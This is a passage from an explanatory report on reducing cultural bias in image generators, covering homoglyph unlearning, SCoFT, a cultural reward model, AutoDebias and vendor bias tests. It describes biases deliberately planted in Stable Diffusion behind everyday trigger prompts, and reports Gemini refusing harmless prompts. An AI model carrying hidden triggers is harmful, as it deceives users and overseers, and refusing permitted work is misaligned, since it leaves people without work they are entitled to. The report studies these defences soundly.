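They therefore developed homoglyph unlearning, which adjusts the existing encoder. They used it on the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

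1. Make two copies of the encoder. Freeze one (E) and train the other (E′).
2. Take 128 English prompts written only in Latin letters, and give the same prompts to both copies.
3. For each of the five homoglyphs, take another 128 prompts and replace one Latin "o" in each. Give the original prompts to E and the altered ones to E′.
4. Adjust E′ to bring its embeddings closer to those from E, and repeat for 500 steps with new batches of prompts.

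If z is an ordinary prompt, z′ is a prompt chosen for a swap, and h is one of the homoglyphs, then

loss = −average of cos(E(z), E′(z)) − sum over h of [average of cos(E(z′), E′(z′ with h))]

Training minimises the loss. The term for ordinary prompts preserves the encoder's normal behaviour, while the sum trains it to treat each homoglyph as an "o". The lowest possible loss is −6, with −1 from the ordinary prompts and −1 from each of the five homoglyphs.

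The two copies start out identical, so the ordinary prompts contribute −1. Suppose the altered prompts start with an average similarity of 0.7 (an invented figure) for each of the five characters. The loss is then −1 − (5 × 0.7) = −4.5. Training can lower it by bringing the altered prompts closer to the originals, but any change to the ordinary prompts cancels some of that gain.

After 500 steps, the measured Relative Bias was nearly gone for all five characters, though the dotted ọ still had a small effect. Image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real photographs, rose from 17.05 to 17.22 (lower is better).

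Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, developers can put the retrained encoder into other systems that use the same CLIP model. Struppek and colleagues expect the method to work for DALL-E 2 but did not test this.

They also report no test on characters left out of the training. All five characters used in training stand in for a small "o", but their list of scripts includes other round characters from Armenian and Bengali, and look-alikes for "A" from Cherokee and Lisu, which an attacker could try. The developer could train on more characters, but each one adds 128 prompts to every step and could make normal behaviour harder to preserve.

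The effect on people who write in other scripts is also unknown. The prompts used to preserve normal behaviour contained only Latin letters, so nothing in the loss protects Greek. The retrained encoder might handle the name Θεσσαλονίκη, which contains an omicron, worse than before. In Vietnamese, ọ is an ordinary letter that distinguishes one word from another. FID would not reveal this damage, because the researchers calculated it with a standard set of English captions.

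### Pictures chosen by the communities

Broader training data is a more direct remedy for defaults and stereotypes than fixing homoglyphs, which would not change the pictures for prompts without unusual letters, such as "a house" or "an Indian family". *SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier models, ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 and Japanese Stable Diffusion, that were trained on millions of relevant pictures and depicted China and Japan better. But many cultures have far fewer pictures online, and nobody can check millions of images for stereotypes.

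Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion (trained the finished model further) on a small set of hand-picked pictures. They recruited at least five people in each of five countries (China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), all of whom had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20–30 captioned pictures from web searches or their own photos. This gave 150–200 pictures per country, covering traditional and modern life.

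A model trained on so few pictures can easily memorise them. To prevent this, the researchers used software to write a plain caption for each picture and penalised the model if the detailed caption produced a very different result from the plain one. They also compared finished pictures by features such as objects, so small differences in colour mattered less.

Their main idea was to use the model's own mistakes as examples of what to avoid. For each community picture, the original Stable Diffusion drew its own version with the same layout, using the plain caption plus a phrase such as "in Korea". Fine-tuning then moved the new model's output toward the community picture and away from the original model's version:

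loss = max[d(new, community) − λ × d(new, original) + m, 0]

Here d is the visual difference between two pictures, λ sets how much the original model's version counts, and m is a safety margin. As an invented example, let λ be 1 and m be 0.1. If the new picture differs by 0.6 from the community picture and by 0.2 from the original model's version, the loss is 0.5. When the differences reach 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is zero and this pair needs no further change.

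To test the result, 51 people with at least five years' experience of one of the five countries ranked sets of four pictures from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). In each set, one picture came from Stable Diffusion, one from the full SCoFT method and two from partial versions of it.

| Question | Stable Diffusion | Full SCoFT |
|---|---|---|
| Which best fits the description? | 3.09 | 1.83 |
| Which best represents the culture? | 3.07 | 1.84 |
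| Which is least stereotypical? | 2.98 | 1.91 |
| Which is least offensive? | 3.07 | 1.78 |

Participants from four of the countries agreed on the order of all four models. In the combined Indian ranking, one partial version came slightly ahead of full SCoFT. CLIPScore, by contrast, was lower for SCoFT (0.799) than for Stable Diffusion (0.813), and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for judging cultural competence.

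This is good evidence of improvement, because people who knew the countries made the judgments. But a ranking shows only that one picture is better than another, and the best of four can still be stereotypical. Each model's four average ranks are also almost the same, so participants may have been judging overall quality as much as stereotypes.

The method depends heavily on who chooses the pictures. Five or six people cannot cover India's regions, religions and castes, and Liu and colleagues say the collection needs more thorough checking. They also appear to have trained a separate version for each country. A system using this approach would have to select a version before drawing, which could be difficult for a prompt about a wedding between a Korean and a Nigerian.

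SCoFT mainly improves pictures for prompts that name a culture. Liu and colleagues also show more varied results for "a photo of a person", but they did not aim to fix the model's default for prompts that name no culture, and they report no measurements for it.

### Rewarding cultural accuracy

Developers could use a reward model that scores cultural accuracy instead of collecting new pictures for each country. Chang and Chen published one in July 2026. They started with a model of about 4 billion parameters that reads both text and images, and trained it on pairs of pictures from *CulturalFrames*, where people had rated pictures of their own country.

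For each pair, training pushes the score of the picture that people preferred above the score of the other. The difference between the scores can be read as a probability:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

One published example compares two pictures meant to show a priest blessing herbs in a German country church. The reward model scored the preferred picture 1.22 and the other 0.51, which gives a probability of about 67% that the first would be preferred. A rater had rejected the second picture because it did not show a church, so the reward model also learns from mistakes that have little to do with culture.

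The table shows how often each method chose the picture that people preferred:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's reward model | 83.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| PickScore | 68.0% |
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |

The new model takes 0.21 seconds per picture, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore, which makes it more practical for training. Its accuracy depends partly on a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. Without that instruction, its accuracy fell to 74.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

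The test favoured the new model somewhat. Chang and Chen removed the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest human scores, which are the hardest to judge, and trained their model on pairs selected in the same way. They acknowledge that the other methods did not have this advantage. They used only about 15% of the remaining 3,323 pairs, roughly 500, for the final test.

They did not use the scores to train an image model, so nobody knows whether the pictures would improve. There is reason for caution, because Abdel Magid and colleagues found that raising the score from two ordinary reward models turned most non-White subjects White. A cultural reward model could have a different side effect. Its instruction penalises stereotypes but also rewards "authentic local artifacts", so an image model might earn high scores by putting such objects in every scene. Developers should therefore test everyday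 prompts, such as an Indian office, as well as weddings and festivals.

### Removing planted biases

Deliberately planted biases need a different defence, because the developer may not know what to look for. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2, including the bald president with a red tie. They then tried to find and remove them:

1. The altered model draws a few pictures from each suspicious prompt.
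2. A model that can read images lists features that appear unusually often and suggests alternatives. For a doctor who always wears a bandana, for example, it might suggest a surgical cap.
3. Further training rewards the alternatives and penalises the planted feature, with CLIP as the judge. This happens in one step out of three, and the other steps use ordinary captioned images to preserve quality.

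Three AI models judged how often the planted features still appeared. Before the repair, the average was 86–90%, depending on the judge. The results afterwards varied more:

| Judge | All 17 biases, after repair | Race, before repair | Race, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 11.8% | 95.0% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 15.7% | 98.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.4% | 100.0% | 43.3% |

The remaining rate of 12–20% is still noticeable, though Cai and colleagues call it negligible. The judges also disagreed widely about race. People who reviewed the pictures agreed that AutoDebias worked better than the alternatives tested.

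After the repair, pictures matched their captions about as well as before, with a CLIP score of 0.322 compared with 0.323. The aesthetic score rose from 0.49 to 0.66, but this is less reassuring because it came from ImageReward, one of the reward models that favoured White faces in tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

AutoDebias also needs suspicious prompts to start from. Naseh and colleagues used pairs of everyday words as triggers, and a defender who never tries the right pair will not find the bias. Once the prompt is known, looking at more pictures improves detection accuracy, which was 68.1% with three pictures and 91.6% with ten.

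Cai and colleagues designed the method for planted biases, and it would miss many ordinary stereotypes. It acts only on features that appear at least 60 percentage points more often than expected. The Union Jack appeared in about 40% of British pictures after prompt revision, which is below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more stereotypes but also more features that belong in the picture. A model would then choose the replacements, including what an Indian woman should wear instead of a sari.

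### Changing the rewriting step

Because prompt revision adds stereotypes of its own, developers could let users read the revised text and turn revision off. Turning revision off might lower image quality for short prompts, since some image models were trained on long captions. Developers could also instruct the revising model to add fewer national symbols or to vary the people it describes.

Google's Gemini app showed in February 2024 how added diversity can go wrong. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people three weeks after launch. Critics, including Elon Musk, accused the company of being "woke" (Morris, 2024).

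Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably do not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts where a range would be wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. Separately, the model became too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts.

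Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or something else, so the episode is not direct evidence about prompt revision. Any method of adding diversity could make the same mistake if it ignores context, such as the fact that "a Viking" narrows the person's ethnicity in a way that "a doctor" does not.

Many prompts fall between these two. For "a family in Lagos", a system should vary clothes, homes, religions and income within Nigeria, and adding people from every continent would not help. Varying the people also does not fix stereotyped backgrounds, such as the dusty street or the chalet.

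### What OpenAI and Google report

In March 2025, OpenAI published bias tests for GPT-4o image generation. One test used prompts whose context determines who should appear, such as "The founding fathers". The people in GPT-4o's images matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. This directly tests for the kind of mistake Gemini made, but the prompts also included "A stereotypical Indian person", for which a stereotyped picture counts as a match.

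OpenAI also tested prompts that leave the person open, such as "a doctor", and used software to classify the people in the pictures:

| Apparent race, prompts for individuals | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

The newer system drew a wider range of people, but most of the change was from White people to Black people. East Asian people became rarer, and Southeast Asian people still made up 0%. The tests covered race, gender and skin tone, but not clothes, buildings or customs.

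OpenAI says no single balance is correct. It planned to add more varied examples to later training, and it eventually aims for open prompts to produce pictures that suit the user's location. That could help someone in Nairobi who asks for a house, but it would also use location as a stand-in for culture.

The company's more recent safety reports focus on prohibited content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules on hate, a prohibited picture got through 0.36% of the time. Neither this card nor the one for Images 2.0 includes a test of cultural or demographic representation. These checks are unlikely to stop most of the stereotypes described here, because a picture of an Indian office where every woman wears a sari doesn't break any rules.

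Google has disclosed less. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Gemini could draw people again, but did not say what results would count as passing. Google does not appear to have published the test results or explained how its current systems determine when to vary the people they draw.
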